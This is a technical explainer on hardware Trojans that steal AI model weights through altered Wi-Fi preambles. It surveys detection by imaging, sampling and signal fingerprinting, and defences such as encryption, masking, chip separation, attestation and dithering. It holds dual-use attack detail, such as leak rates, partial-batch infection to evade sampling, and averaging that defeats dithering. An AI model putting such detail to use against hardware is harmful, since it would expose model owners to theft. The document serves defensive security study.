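This is a rough figure because imaging speed depends heavily on the settings. University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists times from seconds to more than 30 days for a chip of 1.5 by 1.5 mm. Doubling the number of pixels along each side of the image roughly quadruples the imaging time. The newest accelerators have much smaller features than a 28 nm chip, so they would need finer images. However, commercial microscopes designed for imaging chips may be much faster than the one in the Bochum study. In an interview with COMPAMED, a trade fair, Steffen Becker, one of the study's researchers, described a better microscope as a multi-million dollar investment.

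At the same speed, imaging a small 10 mm² chip for a connected device would take 16 days. An inspector concerned only with weight theft could save time by imaging just the digital part of the radio, where the known version of the Trojan makes its changes. However, this might miss a version that changes other parts of the chip.

Becker thinks that the method is worthwhile only when a company already has a concrete suspicion.

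### How many chips to destroy

A company can't sell the chips it has inspected, so it has to inspect a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a large batch has the Trojan and that the company picks *n* chips at random. Each chip has a probability of 1 − *f* of being clean. If inspection never overlooks a Trojan, the company misses it only when all *n* chips are clean, and the probability of that is

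$$P(\text{miss}) = (1 - f)^n$$

The table applies this formula. The last column assumes that a single microscope images all the chips and takes 36 hours for each, the time the 28 nm chip took.

| Share of chips with the Trojan | Chance that a sample of 10 misses it | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding it | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 36 hours |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 7.5 days |
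| 10% | 35% | 29 | 6 weeks |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | 15 months |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 | 12 years |

Inspections sometimes miss Trojans. If an inspection finds the Trojan in an infected chip with probability *d*, the chance of finding no Trojan in *n* chips rises to (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. If *d* is one half and *f* is small, the company needs to inspect about twice as many chips.

Becker told COMPAMED that checking a few random chips could rule out Trojans in a production batch with high probability. That is true if the foundry altered the whole batch, or most of it. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) points out that a foundry might alter only some of the chips. The foundry would need a second set of masks, the stencils that print the circuit, but a valuable target could justify the extra expense.

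This strategy suits weight theft well because a manufacturer usually loads the same model into every unit of a product, so the attacker needs only one infected unit. If 1% of a million cameras had the Trojan, 10,000 would be leaking the same weights. The attacker could buy cameras from a shop and listen to each in turn, and would find a leaking one after about 100 purchases on average.

### Looking inside without destroying the chip

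Sampling would be unnecessary if a company could inspect every chip and still sell it. Researchers have tried several kinds of imaging that leave the circuit intact, but none is yet both detailed enough and practical for checking chips in bulk.

X-rays could show the wiring as well as the cells. A forum thread, *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, quotes Puschner and colleagues as saying that X-ray methods could produce a three-dimensional image of all the metal layers, though the research was at an early stage. According to Dorschel and colleagues, imaging at this level of detail still requires a synchrotron, a very large source of intense X-rays that only a limited number of research centres have.

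Infrared imaging is much simpler, because silicon is transparent to near-infrared light. The engineer Andrew Huang has developed a way to see the silicon inside a packaged chip, but *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*, a news report on the Bochum study, notes that the method lacks the resolution to check individual cells.

Laser scanning gives more detail. In *Trojan Awakener*, Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021) stopped a chip's clock, varied its supply voltage slightly, and scanned the back of the chip with a laser. The varying voltage alters the reflected light differently depending on whether a transistor is on or off, so the scan gives a snapshot of the circuit's state. They compared this with an earlier snapshot of the same design. The method detected changes as small as a single gate on programmable chips from the 28 nm and 20 nm generations. It can find a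 dormant Trojan because the circuit doesn't have to be active during the scan.

But the earlier snapshot has to come from a clean chip. Krachenfels and colleagues were mainly concerned with somebody reprogramming a chip after it had left a trusted company, and that company could take the snapshot before shipping. If the foundry put a Trojan in every chip, the earlier snapshot would include it.

Magnetic imaging detects the currents in a working chip. Ashok and colleagues placed a thin diamond on the chip and shone a green laser into it. Defects in the diamond glow differently depending on the local magnetic field, so a camera can map the currents over an area about 4 mm across. Each image took one to five minutes. A neural network reduced each image to a few numbers, and a clustering program used these to sort the images into groups, without labels showing which came from infected circuits.

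The method found Trojans whose triggers made up as little as 0.5% of the circuit's logic. The weight-stealing Trojan is probably smaller than that relative to a whole chip. It added 1% to the logic in the radio's physical layer, and if that layer made up a tenth of a chip's logic, the Trojan would be only 0.1%. But it runs all the time, which should make it easier to see than a Trojan of the same size waiting for a trigger. Ashok and colleagues tested programmable chips and left custom chips for later work. They removed the chips' packaging for the test, which did some damage to the packages.

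### Why factory tests can miss a leak that never stops

Every finished chip goes through tests for manufacturing defects. Test equipment feeds patterns of bits into the circuit and checks that the outputs match the design. *Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs*, a dissertation, explains that such tests target known kinds of defect and can't reveal malicious additions that nobody has modelled. A Trojan that copies data from memory without disturbing the original gates can pass them all, even if it runs continuously.

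A radio test that checks only whether a receiver can decode the frames would also miss the Trojan. Even comparing the preamble with the Wi-Fi standard can fail if the factory tests the radio before anyone has loaded a model. If the weight memory contains only zeros, and the Trojan lowers a subcarrier's amplitude only for a 1, the preamble is normal.

The factory could avoid this by filling the weight memory with random data before the comparison. Sending the frames over a cable would avoid the interference and echoes of a real room, so the Trojan's changes should be easy to measure. The test would take little time per chip and could cover every chip in a batch, but it would find only changes to the parts of the signal it examines.

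### Fingerprints from power and radio signals

Another way to find a Trojan is to measure a side channel, such as the power a chip consumes or the strength of its radio signal, and look for differences from clean chips. But small manufacturing variations make even clean chips differ slightly, for example in how much power they draw, and these differences can hide a small Trojan.

Trojans in accelerators can be very small. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that detects unusually high values in a few of a neural network's neurons and then makes the network misclassify its input. It doesn't leak weights, but it shows how little circuitry an attacker may need inside an accelerator. The measured increase was at most 0.1% in the accelerator's area and usually less than 0.05% in its power, though power rose 3.4% for one network. Barbaza and colleagues found that the radio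 part of the weight-stealing Trojan had no appreciable effect on power. A test of total power would be unlikely to detect either Trojan.

Measuring the radio signal looks more promising, and researchers have tried it on real chips. For *Silicon Demonstration Of Hardware Trojan Design And Detection In Wireless Cryptographic Ics*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2017) had 40 chips manufactured that encrypt data with AES, a standard cipher, and transmit it by radio. Two Trojans leaked the encryption key, one by slightly changing the signal's strength and the other by slightly changing its frequency. Either could send the whole 128-bit key along with a single 128-bit block of encrypted data.

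Both Trojans kept their changes within the range designers allow for manufacturing variation. Antonopoulos, Kapatsori and Makris report in *Security and Trust in the Analog/Mixed-Signal/RF Domain* (2017) that the power of every infected transmission stayed within three standard deviations of the average for clean ones. Ordinary production tests did not detect either Trojan, but somebody who knew what to look for could recover the key with an antenna and an oscilloscope.

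The detection test used 40 clean chips and 40 of each of the two infected versions. Every chip transmitted the same six blocks of encrypted data while the researchers measured the power of each transmission. The three groups overlapped in a direct plot of the measurements but separated clearly after principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that vary most. A classifier trained only on clean chips could then reject the infected ones.

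This is probably because manufacturing variation tends to make a chip stronger or weaker on all six blocks together, while the Trojan's effect changes with the bits of the key. Antonopoulos and colleagues point out that the attacker can't avoid leaving some regular pattern, because the eavesdropper needs one to read the data.

The same reasoning applies to weight theft, where the changes to the signal depend on the contents of the weight memory. The key-leaking chips are the closest thing to a physical test of fingerprinting against such a Trojan, and the result was good. But the chips were made with very old technology (350 nm) and used a much simpler radio than Wi-Fi. The classifier also needed clean chips to learn from.

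Fingerprinting chips before sale detects a Trojan only if it is active during the test. For Trojans that activate later, Antonopoulos and colleagues describe a small classifier built into the chip that monitors the transmitter during operation. It worked on the same key-leaking chips. However, Ashok and colleagues point out that a foundry that can add a Trojan could also tamper with any on-chip detector.

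### Doing without a golden reference

Most methods for testing finished chips assume that the tester has a golden reference, as Srivastava (2014) observes. A design company can make one by measuring a number of chips, taking some of them apart to confirm that they match the layout, and keeping the measurements of the clean ones to compare with the rest of the batch. The company can then judge thousands of chips while destroying only a few.

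The dissertation on wireless chips describes a method that doesn't require taking any chips apart. The method uses a trusted simulation of the design to predict how clean chips should behave, then adjusts the prediction using measurements from simple test structures that foundries normally put on the same silicon to monitor manufacturing. It worked on real chips, but it requires the design, so it helps the design company and not the buyer of a device.

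Buyers can use clustering, as in the magnetic imaging experiment, to compare their chips with one another without knowing which are clean. But Krachenfels and colleagues note that this works only if the set includes at least one clean chip. If every chip has the same Trojan, they all look alike. A design company could therefore benefit from using both clustering and destructive sampling. Taking apart one chip is enough to find a Trojan that is in all of them, and clustering could find one that is in only a few, if the Trojan is large enough to measure.

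Testers can also compare a chip with itself. Antonopoulos and colleagues describe a test in which a device repeats the same operation, so its current should repeat too. The testers subtract the repeating part and look for unexpected frequencies in what remains. Half of their 240 recordings came from a device with an active Trojan, whose hidden signal was at or below the noise level. The clean recordings had at most three unexpected frequencies each, and the infected ones had more than 380. A buyer could try something similar on a suspect Wi-Fi device by making it send identical frames and checking whether the preambles change, but nobody has reported doing so for weight theft.

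The buyer can also use the public Wi-Fi standard as a golden reference for the short training field, including when monitoring frames in normal use. A deviation that varies with the contents of the weight memory would be strong evidence of a Trojan. A normal preamble would show only that the device was not hiding data in this field during the test, and a buyer without the layout or a chip known to be clean can't conclude much more.

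Little public information exists on how often companies that run AI models audit their hardware. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, writes that corporate AI security has focused for years on the application layer, and the article's headline describes the silicon as something nobody is auditing. This is a journalist's description, not a survey, and some companies may inspect chips without announcing it. Still, it is consistent with the cost of destructive inspection and with Becker's view that the procedure is for cases of real suspicion. A company that buys its devices could ask the supplier for inspection results, which would help against a dishonest foundry but not if the supplier had ordered the Trojan.

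## Protecting weights in the device's memory

A Trojan that escapes every inspection still needs weights it can read. The one that Barbaza and colleagues describe takes them from on-chip memory, where they are unencrypted. Encryption can keep the weights unreadable for part of their path through the device, and several other methods try to protect them along the rest. Researchers developed these protections against other attacks and mostly measured their overhead, so the case for using them against weight theft rests on reasoning.

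### Where the weights become readable

A protected model is kept as an encrypted file in the device's storage, usually a flash memory chip. The device copies the file into external memory, and the accelerator fetches the weights from there a block at a time. In the usual design, a circuit at the entrance to the accelerator chip decrypts each block, and the weights stay unencrypted in on-chip memory until the arithmetic units need them. Some devices use different keys for storage and external memory, so the processor has to decrypt the file and re-encrypt it before placing it in external memory. This gives a Trojan in the processor another opportunity to steal the weights.

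Accelerators typically use the AES cipher in what cryptographers call counter mode, as *SeDA* (2025) explains. If *P* is a block of weights, *C* its encrypted form and *K* the secret key, then

$$C = P \oplus \text{AES}_K(\text{address} \,\|\, \text{version})$$

The address is the block's place in memory, and the version number counts how often the device has written there. AES turns the two into a pad, a string of random-looking bits. XORing the weights with the pad encrypts them, and XORing the result with the same pad decrypts them. The chip knows the address and version number before the data arrive, so it can compute the pad while it waits. Lee and colleagues note that the AES key can be stored in a special register on the chip.

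What a Trojan obtains depends on where it is connected:

| Where the Trojan reads | What it obtains |
|---|---|
| Storage chip | Encrypted weights |
| External memory, or the wires to the accelerator | Encrypted weights |
| Accelerator chip, before the decryption circuit | Encrypted weights |
| On-chip memory | Readable weights |
| Arithmetic units | Readable weights |
| Key register | The key |

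Memory encryption therefore works against a Trojan in a memory chip but not against the published Trojan. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (Xuan, Fu et al., 2026) explicitly states the usual assumption that the attacker can tamper with anything outside the accelerator, but that the accelerator itself is trustworthy.

A designer could move the decryption next to the arithmetic units, so that on-chip memory held only encrypted weights. This would take a lot of circuitry. The AES engine that Xuan, Fu and colleagues use has 9,200 gates and takes 11 clock cycles to decrypt a 16-byte block, or about 1.5 bytes per cycle. Their smallest accelerator has 168 arithmetic units. If each unit needed a new one-byte weight in every cycle, the chip would need 116 of these engines, or more than a million gates. Real accelerators reuse each weight many times, so they would need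 fewer engines. But the chip would have to store the decrypted weight between uses, and a Trojan could read it there.

Some experimental chips do their arithmetic inside the memory, and Lee and colleagues describe a way to keep the weights encrypted even there. The developer XORs the weights with secret bits before storing them, and the chip makes a matching change to the inputs so that the secret bits cancel out in the result. However, the chip has to generate one secret bit for every bit in the model, and a Trojan connected to the generator could undo the encryption.

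Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the problem in principle, because it allows a chip to compute on encrypted data without decrypting them. But it is too slow for a security camera to use. According to Lee and colleagues, one step that it has to repeat frequently can take from several seconds to several minutes, and the chips designed to speed it up need large memories and expensive manufacturing.

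### The key is a smaller target than the model

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) points out that encryption keys are short and have a fixed length, while neural networks can have millions or billions of parameters. This is a serious drawback of encrypting the weights, because a 256-bit key takes only 32 frames to leak, compared with about 21.9 million for MobileNetV3-Large. A device transmitting at full speed would leak the key in about ten milliseconds, and a sensor that transmits once a second would take about half a minute.

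Noise hardly helps. At an SNR of 20 dB, where the eavesdropper got about 7 in every 10,000 bits wrong, the chance that a single copy of the key arrives without an error is

$$(1 - 0.0007)^{256} \approx 84\%$$

The attacker also needs the encrypted model, which may be easy to get, for example by downloading a software update or by buying the same product and copying its storage chip. If the Trojan can reach the key and the attacker can get the file, encryption makes the theft far quicker. Defences that slow the leak would then be of little use.

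Giving each device its own key makes theft harder, because the attacker would then need the encrypted weight file from the same device that leaked the key. That is an obstacle if the device is a camera inside somebody else's factory, but not if the attacker bought the device.

Designers also restrict which circuits can read a key. In NVIDIA's H100, a GPU for data centres, the key that identifies the chip is burned into tiny fuses during manufacture, and only one security processor on the chip can read it, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). This kind of restriction prevents software and other legitimate parts of the chip from reading the key, but a foundry could still add a wire that bypasses it. The circuits that store and use the key are small, so a company with little microscope time could inspect them first. To find an added wire, it would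 have to image the wiring as well as the cells.

A malicious chip designer has an even easier task, because the designer builds the decryption circuit and decides where the key goes.

### The cost of encrypting memory

Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, simulated 13 neural networks on two accelerators, one modelled on an early Google server chip and the other on a Samsung phone chip. They compared their scheme with SGX, which Intel designed for general-purpose processors, and MGX, which takes advantage of accelerators' predictable use of memory. The amount of data that each tamper check covers is called the block size.

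| Scheme | Slowdown, server chip | Slowdown, phone chip | Extra memory energy, phone chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, 64-byte blocks | 22.0% | 21.1% | 29.7% |
| SGX, 512-byte blocks | 8.5% | 5.8% | 22.9% |
| MGX, 64-byte blocks | 10.9% | 11.0% | 12.9% |
| MGX, 512-byte blocks | 4.3% | 2.9% | 9.9% |
| New scheme | Negligible | Negligible | Under 1.6% |

Much of the overhead of the older schemes comes from detecting tampering. The accelerator has to fetch an authentication code with each block of data, and SGX fetches further records to stop an attacker from substituting old data. The new scheme avoids most of this traffic by storing one code per network layer on the chip. Weight theft copies data without changing it, so a designer concerned only with theft could reduce the overhead by leaving out the tamper checks, but an attacker could then alter the model.

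Decryption itself uses little energy. The AES engine described above uses 194.6 picojoules per block, and reading all of MobileNetV3-Large once means decrypting 1.37 million blocks, which takes about 0.27 millijoules. A camera that ran the model on 30 images a second would use about 8 milliwatts for decryption, which is trivial for a plugged-in device but might matter for a sensor that has to run for years on a battery. One engine running at 1 GHz would need 15 milliseconds per pass through the model, so it could just about keep up with the camera. Faster accelerators need several engines or a design like the new scheme's, which uses some extra XOR gates to stretch the output of a single engine.

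### Confidential computing on GPUs

In data centres, memory encryption is part of a broader technology, confidential computing. The processor runs a program inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area designed to prevent the machine's owner and operating system from reading its contents. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the chip and the software it is running. A developer can then run a model on a cloud company's machines without showing the company the weights.

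Confidential computing slows recent GPUs only slightly if the software suits it. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, turning it on reduced the throughput of a 397-billion-parameter language model on B300 GPUs by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1% to 3% on the slightly older B200 with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard software. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower, and energy use did not rise.

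Asad and Grunseid traced most of the avoidable slowdown to the encrypted commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Confidential computing added about 12 microseconds to each command. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 commands for each step of a language model's output, it made the step take 2.41 times as long. Packing the commands into a single submission reduced this to 1.04 times.

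NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so neither source is disinterested. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found a larger slowdown on the older H100. Users waited 21.8% longer for the first word from one model and 27.8% longer from another. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5%. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower throughput with confidential computing on, not by normal throughput.

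None of this hides the weights from the GPU. Gu and colleagues explain that data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory when the GPU processes them. Accounts of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, conflict. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says it adds memory encryption, while *CloakLM* (2026) says weights are unencrypted in its main memory and protected by rules about which programs may read them. NVIDIA's release notes describe encrypted traffic to external memory for one Blackwell model, the RTX PRO 6000. Memory encryption would make little difference to a Trojan inside the GPU, which can read the weights after decryption and doesn't have to follow the rules for programs.

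These guarantees exclude some recent physical attacks. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) summarises one, TEE.fail, in which the attacker takes control of the operating system and puts a small device between a memory chip and its slot. This defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Intel (2025) responded that such physical attacks were already outside the scope of its guarantees. Gu and colleagues note that the guarantees for GPUs also exclude opening the package to probe the connections inside. A Trojan is even deeper in the hardware, as part of the chip that the whole scheme relies on.

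### Splitting each weight into random shares

Masking splits each secret value into random shares, so that somebody who reads one share learns nothing. Its main use is against side-channel attacks. With two shares, *x₁* and *x₂*, a weight *w* becomes

$$w = (x_1 + x_2) \bmod K$$

where "mod *K*" means keeping the remainder after dividing by *K*. Suppose *K* is 1,000 and the weight is 37. The developer picks a random first share, say 812, and the second share has to be 225, because 812 + 225 = 1,037. A Trojan that reads only the 812 has learned nothing, since every possible weight has a second share that would fit. The same is true of the 225.

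The chip can do much of its work without combining the shares. To multiply the weight by 3, it multiplies each share by 3, which gives 2,436 and 675, and then drops the thousands to get 436 and 675. These add up to 1,111, and dropping the thousands again gives 111, which is 3 × 37.

Other steps are harder, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, which many networks do. Neither share reveals whether the full number is negative, so the chip has to convert the shares to a second form of masking, based on XOR, without exposing the number. Alternatively, it can use the XOR form throughout, but this makes ordinary arithmetic inefficient. Lee and colleagues describe an accelerator whose energy use rose 37.9-fold with standard three-share masking. Its designers reduced the increase to 5.5-fold, with 64% more area, partly by allowing only weights that are powers of two. Masked accelerators generally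 need at least about twice the area and power of unmasked ones, and most of the tests used small networks.

Masking is less effective against a Trojan than against someone measuring the chip from outside, because a Trojan can connect to both shares. It then has to send twice as much data, and the eavesdropper adds the shares together to recover the weights. The developer should split the weights before loading them, because if the chip does the splitting, the Trojan can copy them first. Regularly choosing new random shares would complicate the Trojan's circuit, which would have to match the two shares of each weight, but it would not make theft impossible.

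Keeping the shares on different chips looks more promising. Lee and colleagues mention a design in which the accelerator holds one share of the weights, and a separate secure processor holds the other and combines the results. This doubles the computation. If the two chips came from different suppliers and foundries, a Trojan in the accelerator's weight memory would read only random numbers. The accelerator would still receive the inputs to each layer, though, and an attacker who collected enough of them might be able to calculate the weights.

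### Putting the radio on another chip

The published attack needs a connection from the weight memory to the circuit that generates the preamble. If the radio is on a separate chip from another supplier, a Trojan can't make that connection with a hidden wire inside either chip, because only the accelerator has access to the weights and only the radio controls the preamble.

The digital part of the radio has to be moved off the programmable chip, as well as the analogue part, which handles the signal near the antenna. Barbaza and colleagues' prototype already had a separate chip for the analogue part, but the Trojan was in the digital part, on the programmable chip.

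The connection between the chips matters just as much. Gu and colleagues note that devices such as network adapters commonly read and write main memory directly. A radio with such access could collect the weights from external memory unless they were encrypted there. A simple serial link would be safer, carrying only the accelerator's results in a fixed format that an engineer can record and check.

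A Trojan in the accelerator could still hide data in those results. For example, a camera might report ten objects in each image, with four coordinates and a confidence score for each, 30 times a second. Changing the last binary digit of every number would hide 1,500 bits per second without noticeably affecting the results. The weights of the object detector YOLO11n would leak in about 15.5 hours at that rate. Ordinary Wi-Fi encryption would keep these bits from the eavesdropper, but the attacker could get them with a second Trojan in the radio chip, or from the server that receives the results.

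Restricting the output makes leaks much slower. If the camera gave only one yes-or-no answer per minute, at fixed times, the same model would take at least 159 years to leak, and the Trojan would have to give wrong answers to send anything. But a 256-bit key would still leak in a little over four hours. A device that relies on restricted output should therefore keep any valuable key out of the accelerator's reach, or use a key that is worthless without a file the attacker can't get.

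Separating the accelerator from the radio requires a second chip package, more space on the circuit board and some power for the link between them, though the link should need little power if it carries only short results. Manufacturers combine the two partly to avoid these requirements, so a separated device would probably be larger and more expensive, by an amount that depends on the product. Buying the two chips from different suppliers gives less protection if both suppliers use the same foundry. Barbaza and colleagues do not list separation as a countermeasure, and the argument for it is untested, but it blocks the exact route their Trojan takes and does not require knowing what the Trojan looks like.

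### Releasing weights only to approved hardware

A developer can refuse to send the decryption key to a device until the device has identified itself. The Weight Custody Manifest, a standard released by the confidential computing company OPAQUE, does this for models that run on customers' own machines. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the exchange:

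1. The program that will run the model asks a key server for a challenge, a value that is valid only once.
2. The processor, and the GPU if required, sign a statement that includes the challenge and a measurement of the running program.
3. The key server checks the signatures and certificates, whether anybody has revoked them, and whether the statement is fresh.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the server encrypts the key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

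OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much less informative because it runs in an ordinary Python program with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the standard's logic but skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The developer can withdraw access later, but this would not recover weights that have already leaked.

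The delay should be small, since NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. When it comes to weight theft, a bigger limitation is that OPAQUE's tests used data-centre hardware rather than cheap connected devices.

Attestation also doesn't check whether a chip contains a Trojan. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that it verifies the key fused into the GPU, the GPU's identity and the firmware (built-in software) that NVIDIA has signed. A foundry can add a circuit without changing any of these, so a chip with a Trojan could pass every check and receive the weights. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the approved chip produced it, because an attacker may have extracted the signing key, as Pogorelec points out.

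Attestation could still make inspection more useful. A developer could approve only chips from batches that had passed destructive sampling, although the approval would be only as reliable as the inspection. If somebody later found a Trojan in a batch, the developer could stop sending keys to its chips.

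## Disturbing the hidden signal and limiting transmissions

A Trojan that can read the weights still has to get them out of the device, which takes about 22 million slightly altered frames for MobileNetV3-Large. A defender can try to disrupt the alterations, or limit the device to too few frames to carry a full copy. The evidence for these defences comes from other Trojans and other attacks, so how well they would work against weight theft has to be calculated.

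### Hardware dithering

Liu and colleagues' key-leaking Trojans hid data within the range that designers allow for manufacturing variation. Such a Trojan shifts the chip's output slightly for one value of a bit and leaves it unchanged for the other. The eavesdropper doesn't know in advance how strong a particular chip's signal will be, so has to look for the difference between the two levels, which works only if the normal level stays steady.

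With hardware dithering, the transmitter randomly varies its own amplitude and frequency within specification, so that a small offset made by a Trojan becomes hard to tell from a random change. *Hardware Dithering* (Kapatsori, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tests this on a chip made with old 350 nm technology. The chip is based on Liu and colleagues' design and sends its encrypted data as radio pulses, which are stronger and higher in frequency for a 1 than for a 0.

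The chip has four tuning controls, which set the amplitude and frequency of each kind of pulse. Normally the manufacturer sets them once, to correct for manufacturing variation. For dithering, a random number generator picks a new combination of settings for every bit from a small memory. The design company chooses only combinations that keep a 1 clearly distinct from a 0, and loads them into the memory after manufacture so the foundry doesn't know the settings.

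The test Trojan read the encryption key and slightly raised the amplitude and frequency of a pulse whenever the key bit was 1. Without dithering, the eavesdropper sorted the pulses into four groups, one for each combination of data bit and key bit, and recovered the key perfectly. With dithering, it got between 40 and 80 of the 128 key bits wrong in each of 100 transmissions. Its average error rate was 49.3%, about as bad as guessing. The intended receiver made no errors.

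The defence added only the random number generator and the memory to the chip, though Kapatsori and colleagues don't report how much area or power these use. They argue that a foundry can't remove the tuning controls because the chip wouldn't work without them. But the foundry could leave the controls and disable the generator, so the design company would need to check that the settings change.

The eavesdropper in this test also treated each transmission separately, although a Trojan can send the same key many times. Majority voting is useless when half the bits are wrong, but an eavesdropper could average the measured amplitudes first and decide on the bits afterwards. The random changes would tend to cancel, while the Trojan's offset would always point the same way. If the random changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the Trojan's offset is *δ*, the error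 rate after averaging *N* copies is

$$p = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{N}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where *Q*(*x*) is the chance that a normally distributed value lies more than *x* standard deviations above its mean. If *σ* is three times *δ*, the error rate is 43% for one copy and 0.1% for about 340. Needing 340 copies is little protection for a key that fits in a single transmission. It would be a much bigger obstacle for a model that takes hours to leak once.

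Subramani, Volanis and colleagues (2019), in *Trusted and Secure Design of Analog/RF ICs*, a survey from the same group in Texas, describe dithering as lowering the SNR of the covert channel. That is a more cautious description than Kapatsori and colleagues' claim to have neutralised the Trojan, and theory supports it. Farahnak-Ghazani and Nosratinia (2026), in *The Transmitter Trojan Channel*, model a Trojan that alters each transmitted symbol by a fixed rule. They prove that the eavesdropper can reliably receive hidden data at any rate *R₀* that satisfies

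$$R_0 < I(V; Y_0)$$

where *V* is the hidden signal, *Y₀* is what the eavesdropper receives, and *I* is their mutual information, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. They don't model dithering. But if the received signal still depends on the hidden one at all, *I* is above zero and a slow leak remains possible.

### Why random gain fails against the weight-leaking channel

The eavesdropper in the weight theft doesn't need a steady level from one frame to the next, because each frame contains its own reference. Let *A* be the normal amplitude of a subcarrier and *a* the Trojan's reduction, here 0.15. The eavesdropper averages the four unaltered subcarriers to get *A*, then sets a threshold halfway between the two possible levels, at (1 − *a*/2)*A*. If dithering multiplies the whole frame by a random gain *g*, the test for a lowered subcarrier becomes

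$$g(1-a)A < g\left(1-\frac{a}{2}\right)A$$

and *g* cancels. Suppose *A* is 1 and *g* is 0.8. The unaltered subcarriers arrive at 0.80, the lowered ones at 0.68 and the threshold is 0.74, so the eavesdropper reads every bit as before. Random changes to the overall frequency don't help much either, because Barbaza and colleagues' eavesdropper corrects the frequency and phase before reading the bits. This fits the review by Abdelazim and colleagues, which lists dithering only against Trojans that vary the amplitude or frequency of the transmitted signal as a whole.

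Disturbing this channel requires a gain that differs between subcarriers. Suppose the transmitter gives each of the twelve subcarriers a new random gain between 0.85 and 1.15 for every frame. An unaltered subcarrier could then arrive anywhere from 0.85 to 1.15, and a lowered one anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98. Because these ranges overlap, an eavesdropper using the published threshold would misread about 23% of the bits even without noise. The eavesdropper could still bring the error rate below 10⁻⁸ by averaging about 50 copies, but stealing MobileNetV3-Large at full speed would then take about four days instead of two hours.

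However, the intended receiver needs the same field to find the frame. The table compares the distortion from dithering with that from the Trojan, measured as the standard deviation of the twelve amplitudes as a percentage of their mean. The values are calculated assuming that half of the eight hidden bits lower a subcarrier.

| Short training field | Spread of amplitudes | Effect on the intended receiver |
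|---|---|---|
| Trojan, 15% reduction | 7% | None measured |
| Trojan, 20% reduction | 10% | More errors |
| Dithering alone | 9% | Untested |
| Dithering and the 15% Trojan | 11% | Untested |

Judging by the figures, dithering strong enough to slow the theft could also start to harm the connection, although a receiver's tolerance depends on more than this spread.

The random gains also have to be applied only to the short training field. The long training field includes the same twelve subcarriers, so if it had the same gains, a modified eavesdropper could measure them there and divide them out.

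The closest Wi-Fi experiment had a different purpose, which was to hide the tiny hardware imperfections by which a listener can recognise an individual phone. In *Stay Connected, Leave no Trace* (2020), Abanto-Leon, Bäuml and colleagues added a random phase change to each subcarrier, with a new pattern for every frame, and found that the connection kept its quality. Statistical attacks could defeat simple random patterns, so they designed more careful ones. Their method leaves amplitudes unchanged and so wouldn't disturb the weight-leaking channel, but it shows that a Wi-Fi transmitter can vary its subcarriers separately and still communicate.

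Other researchers randomise the signal to stop listeners from locating people or devices. Ghiro, Cominelli and colleagues, in *Wi-Fi Localization Obfuscation*, built such a defence into openwifi, an open-source Wi-Fi design. Stephan, Euchner and ten Brink (2025), in *CSI Obfuscation*, showed that a receiver with several antennas can locate a single-antenna transmitter despite such randomisation. Their attack probably wouldn't work for weight theft, because it recovers the effect of the surroundings, which differs from antenna to antenna. The dithering and the Trojan's changes are both part of the transmitted signal, so they reach every antenna together.

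Dithering is mainly useful to a design company that distrusts its foundry, because a malicious designer could leave it out or tell the eavesdropper how to predict the random values.

### Replacing the preamble

The short training field is the same in every frame, so a device could discard the one it generates and send a clean copy. A second stage, between the circuit that builds the frame and the antenna, would store the correct pattern and insert it into each frame. This would completely remove the hidden bits of the known channel, so a receiver could not recover them by averaging more copies. Barbaza and colleagues don't discuss this idea, and only reasoning supports it.

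An attacker who expected a clean preamble could hide the weights elsewhere in the transmission. The first column of the table is based on Abdelazim and colleagues' list of known covert channels. The other two columns give the likely effect of a second stage that replaces the preamble and of one that decodes the frame into ordinary data and builds a new frame.

| Where the Trojan hides data | Replacing the preamble | Rebuilding the whole frame |
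|---|---|---|
| Amplitudes in the short training field (the weight theft) | Removes it | Removes it |
| Phase of the short training field | Removes it | Removes it |
| Small frequency shifts in the payload | Leaves it | Removes it |
| Extra subcarriers | Leaves it | Removes it |
| The repeated section that separates payload symbols | Leaves it | Removes it |
| Small displacements of the payload's signal points | Leaves it | Removes it |
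| Error-correcting code | Leaves it | Removes it if the stage corrects the errors |
| Strength of the whole frame | Leaves most of it | Removes it |
| Time between frames | Leaves it | Leaves it unless the stage also changes the timing |

*Demonstrating and Mitigating the Risk of an FEC-Based Hardware Trojan* (Subramani, 2019) describes a Trojan that uses the error-correction channel. A completely rebuilt frame still contains the original message, so neither kind of stage would stop a Trojan that hides weights in the device's own results.

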